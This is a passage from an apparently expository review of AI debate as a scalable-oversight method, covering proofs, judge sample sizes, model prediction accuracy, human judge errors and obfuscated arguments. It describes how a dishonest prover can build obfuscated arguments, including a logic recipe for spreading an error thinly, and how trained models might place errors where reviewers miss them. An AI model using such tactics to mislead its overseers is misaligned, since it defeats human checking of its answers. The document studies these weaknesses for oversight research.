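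A dishonest challenger can also stop the debate at any point. Against an honest prover, it wins this way at most 1 time in 50, because the judge's sample is misleading at most that often. To account for this, the proof compares the debate with an altered procedure, M′, which changes a final "yes" to "no" 1 time in 50. M′ therefore outputs "yes" with probability at most 49/50, so stopping the debate can't make the prover's chance of winning lower than the chance that M′ outputs "yes".

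The honest models' own estimates can be unlucky as well. They take enough samples to keep this risk below 1/(50*T*) at each step, and so below 1/50 over the whole debate. For a true answer, an honest prover wins with probability at least

(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.634,

which is above 3/5. For a false answer, a dishonest prover wins with probability at most

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The 1/25 comes from a similar alteration to M, which turns some final "no" verdicts into "yes".

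The written proof has a gap when M asks the same question more than once, because changing one answer in O also changes the repeats. For example, a procedure could ask one question two million times and output "yes" if the first million replies contain at least 500 more yeses than the second million. If people split evenly on the question, it outputs "yes" about 24% of the time, so the right verdict is "no". Changing the probability of a yes for all two million replies together makes little difference to this rate, and K = 1 is a valid bound.

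But the prover can state 50.2% throughout the first million and 49.8% throughout the second. Both errors are small enough for an honest challenger to let them pass. The first million then lead by about 4,000 on average, which makes "yes" almost certain, even though under the theorem a false answer should win at most 40% of the time.

The remedy is to define K using oracles that may answer the same question differently each time. Under this definition, K for this procedure is at least several hundred, and the judge would demand much more precision. Procedures that ask many people the same question, including the majority votes above, need this stricter definition, though it doesn't change their values of K.

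### The computer-checked version

The researchers also proved the main theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem "fairly simple" and the exercise a useful way to learn the newest version of Lean. His code gives the prover, the challenger and the judge the whole record at every step. Because the record grows each time, no question repeats exactly, which avoids the gap in the written proof.

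The Lean protocol also replaces the joint draw with an external source of randomness. According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the protocol measures K for each input separately, whereas the paper takes the worst case over all inputs. This makes the theorem slightly stronger, because a procedure with a clear majority on one contract no longer needs the precision required for a close vote on another.

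The computer-checked proof covers only part of the paper's theorem. It counts queries to the oracle but not other computing time or memory, so it doesn't confirm how long the judge takes to look up and read the relevant entries.

The constants in the Lean version also differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. The most visible difference is only in notation. The Lean version has completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5, which Irving explained are probabilities of success that only need to exceed 1/2. Soundness of 3/5 means that an honest challenger defeats a false answer at least 3/5 of the time, so the false answer succeeds at most 2/5 of the time, as in the paper.

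### How many people the judge has to ask

The number of human answers that the proof requires is enormous. For K = 1, *d* is 150 and the judge collects

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

answers to settle one dispute. At two minutes each, that is about 660,000 hours of work, or more than 300 years for one person working full time. For K = 6, as in the majority vote, the figure is 716 million.

Nobody would run the protocol with these numbers. Theorists choose constants that make a proof easy to follow, since a smaller constant would not change an O(K²) result. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true value, is tighter here than the inequality in the paper. Using it cuts the judge's sample from 19.9 million to 3.3 million without weakening the guarantee.

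Most of the cost comes from the precision. With K = 1, the judge has to measure people's opinions to within about 0.08 percentage points, whereas ordinary opinion polls are content with a few points. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a share to within ε with a chance of error of at most α takes

ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

answers. For a tolerance of five percentage points and 99% confidence, this is ln(200)/0.005, or about 1,060. At two minutes each, people would spend about 35 hours on one dispute. Accepting 90% confidence would lower the number to about 600, but halving the tolerance would raise it to about 4,240.

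Whether five points is precise enough depends on M. Suppose the models predict the shares almost perfectly, which is a demanding assumption, and the judge rules for the challenger when the sample differs from the stated share by at least five points. An honest prover then wins at least 99% of disputes, and a prover whose stated share is off by ten points or more loses at least 99%. A prover with a smaller error may still win, so M has to give the right verdict even if every stated probability is wrong by nearly ten points.

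The chain with 101 people per step can tolerate errors of 10 percentage points in estimated approval. If approval at every step is estimated at 80% instead of 90%, all 10,000 majorities are still practically certain to approve. If only 10% of people would approve a bad step, an estimate of 20% still won't produce a majority for it. About 1,060 human answers can therefore replace more than a million. The original chain, with one person per step, would fail immediately with such errors.

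### When the saving disappears

People could also run M themselves, without any debate, which takes at most *T* human answers. The protocol takes some constant times K² human answers, so if K is about √*T*, it saves nothing, however long the trace is. For a trace of a million steps, this happens at a K of about 1,000 even if the constant is 1.

An evenly split vote is right at this limit, since its K grows like 0.8√*N* and the trace contains at least *N* questions. The original chain is far beyond the limit because its K is of order *T*. Running that chain takes 10,000 human answers, but settling a single dispute would take tens of millions of human answers, even with a constant of 1.

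The constant in the proof makes the saving disappear much sooner. For K = 1, settling a single dispute takes 19.9 million answers, so it saves answers only if running M directly would take more than that. For K = 6, running M would have to take more than 716 million. A panel of 1,060 saves answers once M needs more than 1,060, provided that M can tolerate the coarser measurement.

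## When models predict the judge wrongly

The theorems assume that both models have access to the same oracle as the judge. In practice, the judge asks real people, while the models must predict those people's answers from what they learned in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming very accurate predictions on every question may overestimate the models' ability.

### How accurate the predictions have to be

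In the stochastic protocol, an honest prover must state each probability to within 1/(8*d*). For K = 1, *d* is 150, so the margin is 1/1200, or about 0.083 percentage points. If 75% of people would call a study flawed, the prover must give a figure between 74.92% and 75.08%.

In the proof, each honest model reaches this precision by sampling 192 *d*² ln(100*T*) answers at every step. A trace of 1,000 steps requires about 50 million samples per step. A real model can only sample its own predictions, which removes random noise but not bias. If it predicts a share of 76%, it will get 76% however many samples it draws. The judge rules for the challenger when the human share differs from the stated one by 1/600 or more, so this honest prover would lose almost every dispute over that step.

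These constants are much stricter than they need to be. Suppose that both models' predictions are always within η of the truth, and that the judge asks enough people to measure each share almost exactly. The judge can then set the tolerance just above η, so that an honest prover wins any dispute. The challenger's own prediction may also be off by η, so it can be sure of winning only if the stated share is more than about 2η from that prediction. A dishonest prover can therefore get away with errors of up to about 3η, which raise the probability of a "yes" verdict by at most 3Kη. For a false answer, that probability starts below 1/3 and has to stay below 1/2. The protocol therefore works if 3Kη is less than 1/6, or

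η < 1/(18K).

The predictions can be off by 5.6 percentage points for K = 1 and by 0.9 points for K = 6. This partly answers a question Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023, whether the models could manage with an approximately correct oracle. The models can if *no* prediction is off by more than η.

This condition is hard to meet because a dishonest challenger can search the whole trace for the worst prediction. If a prover's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, most of its predictions are good, but the largest error in 10,000 steps will typically be about eight points. With a panel of 1,060 people and a tolerance of five points, the prover would lose a dispute over that step more than 95% of the time.

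### Mistakes over a long trace

On a question with one agreed answer, the prover's prediction is either right or wrong. If the prover errs independently on 0.1% of steps, the chance that a 1,000-step trace contains no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table shows the same calculation for other lengths and error rates.

| Steps in the trace | 0.1% errors per step | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
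| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

The challenger has a similar problem. Suppose the prover's first error is at step 700, and the challenger, which has run the procedure itself, also makes one mistake per thousand steps. The challenger then has about a 50% chance of making a mistake before step 700. If it does, the first difference between the two records is the challenger's own error, and the challenger loses if it disputes that step.

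However, the challenger can recheck the first difference it finds before deciding whether to dispute it. It can put far more effort into that entry than it could into each of the 1,000, and if its own record is wrong, it can correct it and carry on.

### How each failure shows

A wrong verdict can come from the prover, the challenger or the judge, and some of these failures are much easier to notice than others.

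| Failure | Effect on the debate | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| The prover mispredicts the judge | It can lose while defending a true answer | Human rulings contradict its predictions |
| The challenger invents an error | It loses the dispute, and any real error elsewhere survives | Human rulings go against the challenger |
| The challenger misses an error | The false answer stands | None, unless developers know where the error is |
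| The judge is consistently wrong | Both models correctly predict the mistaken answer | None, because rulings match predictions |

Human rulings provide few corrections, since people rule on at most one disputed prediction per debate and never see the others. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' set-up uses no human feedback, and developers trust the prover's answer if the challenger doesn't object.

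During training, developers may also replace the human judge with a reward model, which learns to imitate human ratings from a limited sample. The prover and challenger would then learn to predict the reward model, including its mistakes.

### Predicting what people will say

Current models predict human judgements fairly well when people agree, but much less well when they don't. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a set of conversations. A language model's yes-or-no ratings scored 0.93 on turns where all five people agreed, 0.80 where a majority did, and 0.755 where there was only a plurality. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns.

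The stochastic protocol also requires the models to predict *how much* people disagree. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a similar ability on 498 requests, whose politeness five people had each rated from 1 to 25. A model that could identify contentious requests should have been less confident about them, but none of the six models was. The correlation between a model's confidence and the spread of the human ratings never exceeded 0.14, and where it was statistically significant, the model was *more* confident about contentious requests.

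Five ratings are a noisy measure of disagreement, and the models gave their confidence in a label instead of predicting how opinion would split. Still, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same gap for emotions. Models can be trained directly to predict disagreement, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) tries to calibrate model raters to the distribution of human preferences.

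Mispredictions also tend to follow patterns. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and a human annotator used the same guide to classify 2,203 claims that models had made about Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. Many of their disagreements were between the same few pairs of categories. In 51 cases, a verdict rested on a false claim, and the annotator labelled the verdict false while the model assessed it separately from that claim.

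In the furniture bill, lines 9 and 10 are wrong but follow from the lines they use. If the judge's instructions don't say whether a line must be correct or only follow from the lines it uses, the prover could mispredict the ruling every time this situation comes up. Voting among copies of the model wouldn't help, but a mistake with a clear pattern should take relatively few human rulings to correct.

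### Predicting experts on research proposals

The most relevant test so far concerns the kind of expert judgement that a debate about AI safety research would need. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues built the test from 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked that researcher's favourite 60% of the time, while other researchers would pick it an estimated 77% of the time. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI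 agents.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The human figure is also rough, because Baig and colleagues sampled scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher, sometimes using a different researcher for each proposal in a pair. For the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, the human figure is 83%, which widens the gap.

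Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. The proposals answered questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. On those 18 pairs, hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5's accuracy also rose with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

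Debate would have a serious problem if a model's answers depended on the order in which it read the material. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. An error that large would exceed any realistic tolerance, and two fresh copies of the model that read the same material in different orders would contradict each other.

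However, TASTE measures something slightly different from what the prover needs. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, counting those who weren't confident. An accurate prover should therefore predict a nearly even split for a typical pair. That prediction would be correct by the protocol's standard, but it wouldn't help pick one researcher's favourite. The test deliberately leaves out most such pairs.

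Among strongly confident researchers, agreement after discussion was 68% before Baig and colleagues required a two-point gap. The judge's procedure could also require people to discuss a question first, so the models would have to predict their views after the discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little to form a considered opinion. The published timetable does allow ten minutes per proposal, with six alone and four in discussion.

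Models that score low can still be good at research. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight research problems, and a separate AI agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the computing power for experiments. A model can evidently be better than the judge at a task without knowing what the judge will say about it. In a debate, an honest prover in that position might lose even though its answer is better than the one the judge would have given.

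*IdeaTaste* (2026) similarly found that more than 90,000 proposals from six models resembled research published the following year in broad direction, but not in specific approach.

### Finding the first wrong step

A challenger also has to find errors. In ProcessBench, the standard test from 2024, a model reads a maths problem with a written solution and must name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the test scores faulty and correct solutions separately, which separates missed errors from invented ones.

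The balance between the two varies a lot from model to model. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports results for four models on ProcessBench's school-maths problems. In the simplest method, each model checked the whole solution at once.

| Model | Invented an error in a correct solution | Failed to name the first error in a faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% | 54% |
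| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21% | 19% |

A challenger does more harm by missing an error than by disputing a correct trace. If it disputes a step in a correct trace, a competent judge rules for the prover, and the dispute only wastes some of the judge's time. If the trace is faulty and the challenger overlooks the error or disputes a sound step instead, a false answer wins.

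None of these four is among the strongest current models. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (November 2026), a model used as a judge found the exact first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions from the easier parts of ProcessBench and correctly passed 97 of 100 sound ones. It came within one step of the error in 94 of the faulty solutions, but a challenger in a debate still loses if it is one step off.

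Scores are lower on harder tests. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses Hard2Verify and DeltaBench, two newer benchmarks with much longer reasoning, instead of ProcessBench. On Hard2Verify, the strongest process reward models score between 0.35 and 0.60, where 1 would mean labelling every step correctly. These scores exclude models that write out a critique, which may do better. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several process reward models already generalised poorly to the harder problems in ProcessBench.

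Length makes it especially hard to find the first error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests models on records of AI agents using tools. On the longest quarter of the records, accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points on individual steps, depending on the model, and by 11 to 22 points at finding the first error. This fits the arithmetic above, because to name the first error a model must also be right about every earlier step. Traces for a debate could be hundreds of times longer than anything in these tests.

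Steps that require judgement are also harder to check than calculations. In *EngTrace* (2025), which covers engineering problems, an expert found real errors in 171 of the 189 steps flagged by an automatic arithmetic check. A model judge flagged 15 steps in solutions with correct final answers, but only seven contained real errors. Together, the two checks found 36% of the flawed steps in those solutions.

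A wrong result often becomes obvious only later than the step that caused it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* proposes a method that separates where an error becomes visible from where it began, which generally improved the models' accuracy. Challengers would benefit from the same technique. But the errors in all these tests arose naturally. A trained prover would have an incentive to put its error where the challenger is least likely to look, so the scores are probably higher than they would be in debate.

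### When most people make the same mistake

Better predictions don't help when the judge is wrong. Suppose 90% of raters don't realise that a high dropout rate can bias a trial. An honest prover predicts that only 10% will call the study flawed, and an honest challenger agrees, so the study stays in the review. Even if a challenger disputed the step, the raters' answers would confirm the prover's prediction.

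Training could make this worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation will concentrate AI systems' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. It also predicts that the mistakes will look unlike human ones, which would make a reviewer's experience less useful. The online version adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. If 40 judgements in the caffeine review all reflect the same misconception about dropouts, they aren't 40 independent pieces of evidence.

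Past experiments may also make human judges look better than they will be in future. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding. They conclude that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the oracle gives wrong answers to some questions. They distinguished errors on a random subset of questions from errors on an arbitrary subset of limited size.

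Random errors are fairly easy to handle if rewording a question gives people a fresh chance to get it right. Suppose people are wrong about a random 5% of wordings. If the judge's procedure asks each question in nine wordings and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong about 0.003% of the time, and every step of a 1,000-step trace is right about 97% of the time. But people who don't understand dropouts will probably give the wrong answer to all nine wordings. These errors are closer to the arbitrary kind, where nobody knows in advance which questions people get wrong.

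### Letting the challenger overrule some answers

In May 2025, Irving proposed a way to handle human errors when it isn't known which answers are wrong. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. The challenger can then choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ, and whenever the debate uses one of them, the challenger can replace the human answer with any answer.

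An honest challenger uses this power to correct the judge's mistakes, but a dishonest one uses it to attack true answers. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that still holds whichever ε-fraction of human answers is lost. Irving argues that if both models have unlimited computing power and play optimally, the prover wins exactly when such an argument exists.

The rule favours arguments with several independent lines of support. Suppose μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions about caffeine studies, and ε is 1%, so the challenger can overrule 100 answers. If the prover's argument is a single chain, overruling one answer breaks it. If it rests on 201 separate questions and the majority decides, the challenger can overrule 100 of them and still lose by 101 to 100, but few real claims have that much independent support.

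The result depends heavily on μ. If μ covers a million equally likely questions of all kinds, even an ε of 0.1% lets the challenger overrule 1,000 answers. Those could include the answers to every human-judgement query in the trace, in which case most true answers would lose along with the false ones.

Wei Dai made this objection with an analogy in a comment on the proposal. Suppose that instead of people, the oracle is a device that correctly reports whether any computer program will eventually stop, and that the debate is about one program. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so the challenger can overrule them all. The prover then wins only if it can prove its case without the oracle. Dai assumed that the challenger chooses which answers to overrule after seeing the question, as in Irving's protocol.

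Narrowing μ limits the challenger's power, but the assumption about human error then has to hold for that narrower set. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained models raise in debates. Developers can observe the distribution of model-raised questions by running the models, but these may be the questions on which people are least reliable, particularly if *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is right about optimisation. Irving calls the protocol "misleading as stated" until someone specifies μ.

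In practice, the challenger can't write out its decision for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of it, which he calls Cliff, after it has seen the question under debate. Whenever a human-judgement query comes up, the protocol asks Cliff whether to overrule the answer and then resets it, so that earlier queries can't influence later ones. Developers can check that Cliff doesn't overrule too often by testing it on questions drawn from μ. About 4,000 questions would be enough to tell a rate of 1% from 2%, and no people are needed for the test.

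However, Cliff has to work out which answers matter before seeing where the debate goes. Irving considered letting the challenger make these choices as the debate proceeds, but different branches can ask overlapping questions, and he doesn't know how to divide the allowance between them. He also isn't sure what guarantee remains when the models have limited computing power. Chen and colleagues' later work on procedures that tolerate some wrong answers doesn't use a challenger.

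Someone also has to choose ε. Dai asked how an experiment could measure it when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, and that developers could compare ordinary judges' answers with these. This helps only with mistakes that the extra effort removes.

*Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests analysing judges with signal detection theory, which gives one measure of how well a person tells flawed studies from sound ones and another of how readily they call a study flawed. Changing the threshold for calling a study flawed could fix the problem if raters can tell the difference but are too reluctant to object, but no threshold will fix it if they can't tell the difference.

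Irving's other suggestion is to raise ε until the protocol starts to block useful work, then lower it slightly. He admits this "isn't amazing". It would show how much human error the protocol can tolerate, but not whether people make fewer errors than that.

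## When no one can locate the error

A judge who never makes a mistake will still accept a false answer if the challenger can't find the step where the argument goes wrong. The pointing protocol deals with this by having the prover write out every step, but the full trace for a large task may be too long to write. Researchers had hoped that the models could write out only the part they disagree about. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) concluded from debates between people that a dishonest debater can often defeat this approach with an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the error.

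### Opening only the disputed part

In recursive debate, the prover splits its answer into a few subclaims that together imply it. The challenger picks one it thinks is false, and the prover splits that one too. They continue until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. The 2018 prime-counting game works this way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a pull request, a set of changes to a program that is submitted for review before the team adopts it. The prover writes the code, and the challenger claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The prover traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right. The challenger then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a function from a library of ready-made code. The prover cites the library's documentation, and the challenger replies that the live system runs a different version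 from the one documented. A person can quickly check which version is running without understanding the pull request.

Suppose every claim splits into *q* = 10 subclaims, and a person can judge the claims reached after *d* = 3 rounds of splitting. The full argument has 10³ = 1,000 claims at the bottom, but a recursive debate needs only 30 subclaims, ten at each level. With six levels, the full argument has a million claims at the bottom, and the debate needs 60 subclaims.

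This matters most when a model reaches an answer through a shortcut that people can't follow. Spelling out the reasoning in human terms could take far longer than reaching the answer did. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could spell out small parts of such an argument to show that the rest was sound, but the challenger has to identify which parts to spell out.

### A number that is certainly not prime

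Suppose the prover claims that 91 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so the prover only has to rule out 2 to 9. It makes two subclaims: no number from 2 to 5 divides 91, and no number from 6 to 9 does.

The challenger can show that 91 isn't prime without finding a factor. For any prime *p* other than 2, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64. This proves that one of the subclaims is false, but it doesn't show which. Because 91 is small, the challenger can try all eight divisions. It finds that 7 divides 91 and disputes the second subclaim.

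Barnes and Christiano use a much larger number, RSA-2048, which has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime with the Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of the remainder test above. But no known algorithm for ordinary computers can find the factors of such numbers in polynomial time, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this. Trying every candidate would take around 10³⁰⁸ divisions.

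The prover picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none between X and the square root. It chooses X so that, as far as either model can tell, the factor is equally likely to be on either side. The challenger knows that one subclaim is false but has to guess which, because if it could reliably tell, it could find the factor by repeated halving. The prover splits the chosen range again, and the challenger guesses again. After about 1,000 rounds, a single candidate remains. The judge divides by it, almost certainly finds that it isn't a factor, and rules for the prover.

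This is an obfuscated argument, in which both models can detect that there is an error but neither can feasibly locate it. The prover doesn't need to be more capable than the challenger to produce one.

The challenger could try to show that the prover is bluffing by multiplying two large primes of its own and asking a fresh copy of the prover which range contains a factor of the result. But the copy can answer that it doesn't know, which proves nothing about RSA-2048 unless the two questions are equally hard. Outside number theory, it is also much less clear how the challenger would produce a matching question whose answer only it knows.

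### What guessing achieves

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that a challenger facing an obfuscated argument "can do no better than random guessing". If one of *q* subclaims is false at each of *d* levels, a challenger that guesses at random reaches the false claim at the bottom once in *q*^*d* debates. For *q* = 10 and *d* = 3, that is once in 1,000. Even a challenger that could rule out half the subclaims at every level would succeed only once in 125.

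Repeating the debate doesn't help much when the error can only be found by guessing. The judge would need about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching it, and could instead have checked all 1,000 claims at the bottom, which recursion was meant to make unnecessary. In training, the prover would be rewarded for the false answer 999 times out of 1,000.

A random challenge is much more likely to find an error if an argument can be wrong only when many of its subclaims are wrong. Li and colleagues consider a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the prover lists 66 that meet this standard. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must fail, so a paper picked at random from the list fails about a quarter of the time. Over three levels of such claims, random challenges succeed about once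 in 60 debates. But if the prover lists only 50 papers, the claim is false if even one of them fails, so the challenger's chance can be as low as 1 in 50 per level, or 1 in 125,000 over three.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be trustworthy only where a random search would find the flaw, because the argument is either small or would fail only if it had many flaws. They believe that many important decisions cannot be supported by such an argument.

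### The 2020 trials with human debaters

The trials were part of a project to find rules that let non-experts get correct answers from experts, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in an earlier report, *Writeup*. The debaters argued for right and wrong answers to physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

Judges recruited through the online service Positly were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers added a screening test. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition ensured that the debate problems would be hard for them.

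The early rules left dishonest debaters plenty of ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each one.

| What a dishonest debater could do | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Make true claims that are misleading together | The debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
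| Use an ambiguous phrase and settle its meaning later | Cross-examination |
| Keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| Exaggerate a probability | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |

The last change was necessary because a debater who is scored only on winning usually gains from small exaggerations. If the true probability is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, the exaggerated figure looks better 98% of the time.

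Cross-examination needs a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. People cannot be copied, so the researchers brought in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question. This gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant.

None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. At the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than checking every claim.

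An expert can be sure of an answer and still be unable to find the error in an opponent's argument, because the expert's reasons may have nothing to do with that argument. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may recognise the right approach at once, but that doesn't help them find a slip in a long derivation that takes a different approach.

These trials are good evidence that skilled people can build such arguments, but weaker evidence about how often the arguments would win. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, one of the researchers replied that they hadn't tested this systematically.

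### How to spread an error thinly

Barnes and Christiano also describe a general method for a dishonest debater. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and that the subclaim implies the answer, then defends both claims in the same way.

Their example from formal logic shows why this works. "X ⇒ Y" means "if X, then Y", and it is false only when X is true and Y is false. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A with an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and A ⇒ F. Exactly one of these is false. The debater then picks two more such statements, B and C, and replaces the two claims with four:

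| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, whichever of A, B and C are true. If the three statements are independent, each claim has a 1 in 4 chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

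The recipe depends on finding statements whose truth the challenger doesn't know, because a challenger that knew whether A, B and C were true could name the false claim immediately.

### Why the judge can't simply reject such arguments

If the judge rejected every argument that the challenger said had an error somewhere, obfuscated arguments would always lose. But a dishonest challenger could then defeat any long, true argument by making the same claim, so the protocol would remain sound but no longer be complete.

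The honest debater can offer a two-part proof that RSA-2048 isn't prime: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that one part must be wrong, though it can't say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause real trouble. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that errors in the proof would be easy to find, whereas factors of a 617-digit number would not be.

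The physics arguments were much harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments already contained around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. At the bottom of the tree, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was almost 100% or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is probably unrealistic.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. The researchers had considered this too, but they worried that debaters would have no good way to justify an expert's suspicion to a layperson, because the suspicion may rest on a feeling, gained from solving many problems, that an approach will get messy.

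### Tests with language models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the human trials as a sign that training may lead models to obfuscate in some settings. Experiments with language models have so far provided little evidence on this. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving wrote that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. He hoped for more trials with people and for datasets designed to test for the problem.

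In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on a protocol meant to counter obfuscation, using questions about long reading passages. Training never got far enough to test whether the protocol does this. The prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim, and the second model's accuracy at judging subclaims stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow, and they acknowledge that they didn't build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation.

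*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. It compared debate with a set-up in which the judge heard only from the model defending its solution. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and debate made no measurable difference.

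That is what one would expect if a challenger helps only when it can spot errors the judge would miss. But the errors in the successful pairings were ones a capable model could find, and the critics could often give concrete evidence, such as an input on which a program fails. Elasky and colleagues distinguish their protocol from those designed to deal with obfuscated arguments.

### Writing everything out, and what it costs

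Another reader of *Debate update* proposed that each debater write out their whole argument at the start, so that the other could quote any unsupported passage. One of the researchers agreed that this works, and expected practical debates to look much like it. However, the argument has to be short enough to write down.

Doubly-efficient debate relies on the same condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that an honest challenger with a complete trace can find the error by rerunning the judge's procedure, which takes about as long as an honest prover needs to write the trace.

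This defeats the trick with RSA-2048. If the prover tries to rule out every possible factor, it has to write about 10³⁰⁸ entries, which is impossible. It could instead run the Miller–Rabin test, which takes about 2,000 squarings and some other multiplications per run. For almost any starting number the test chooses, a trace that ends in "prime" must then contain a wrong entry, and the challenger finds it by repeating the calculation.

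The drawback of a complete trace is its length. In the recursive version of the pull request debate, the prover explained one function, and then one step of it, because the challenger asked. With a complete trace, the prover has to explain every piece of the code in advance, even if the challenger then accepts the code without objection. This includes explaining which version of each library the live system runs and why the code works with that version.

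*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats obfuscation as the main reason a debate might fail to reproduce the result of the judge's full procedure. Expanding the whole debate would expose the error, but the models may lack the computing power to do it. Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid both obfuscation and the full expansion by replacing the challenger's choice with probability estimates.

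### The same weakness in amplification

In amplification, the problem can arise even if nobody is dishonest. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes described the method as training a model to stand in for a very large tree of small tasks. Any split in that tree may include a question the model can't answer.

Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime, and asks one copy of the model to search for factors in the lower half of the range and another to search the upper half. Both search for a while, find nothing and report that there are no factors. The person wrongly concludes that the number is prime, and the next model learns this answer. Splitting the question into the steps of the Miller–Rabin test would have given the right answer.

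In the comments on *Debate update*, one of the researchers explained that it isn't always possible to tell a good tree from a bad one without expanding the whole tree. It would help if copies of the model reported when they couldn't answer a question, but a model can misjudge which questions it can answer. Christiano and colleagues' amplification experiments avoided the difficulty by using hand-written rules to split each task into questions the model could learn to answer.

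## Replacing the challenge with probability estimates

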